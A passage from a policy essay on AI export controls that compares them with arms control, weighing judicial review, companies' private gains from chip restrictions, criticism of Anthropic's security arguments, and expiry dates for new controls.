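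Courts could play a larger part in AI controls than they do in arms control. They cannot review a decision to put an item on the Munitions List, but they heard both of Anthropic's cases. Congress could allow similar review of AI controls, though judges may defer heavily on security questions, as the D.C. Circuit did.

### How much private gain is acceptable?

An export control can be worth having even if it makes some companies richer. If restricting chips keeps China's military from developing better weapons, Anthropic's profit doesn't reduce that benefit. On this view, critics should ask how much danger a control removes and how much it burdens everyone else, and worry less about who gains.

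That seems right for gains that come from the control itself. The government cannot deny chips to Chinese developers without helping their American competitors. But when a large American firm gains because a startup cannot afford the paperwork, that gain makes nobody safer, and an exemption or subsidy could often remove it at little risk.

The argument weakens when companies treat their own success as part of the security case. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticizes Anthropic for combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive lead. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second. Protecting model weights from theft, for instance, reduces the risk of misuse whichever country is ahead.

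How easily the government can undo a mistake also matters. Commercial satellites stayed under ITAR for about 15 years, long enough for European manufacturers to develop "ITAR-free" alternatives. Foreign AI developers would need much less time to take advantage of a bad rule. Congress could reduce that risk by giving each new control an expiry date, so officials would have to justify keeping it.
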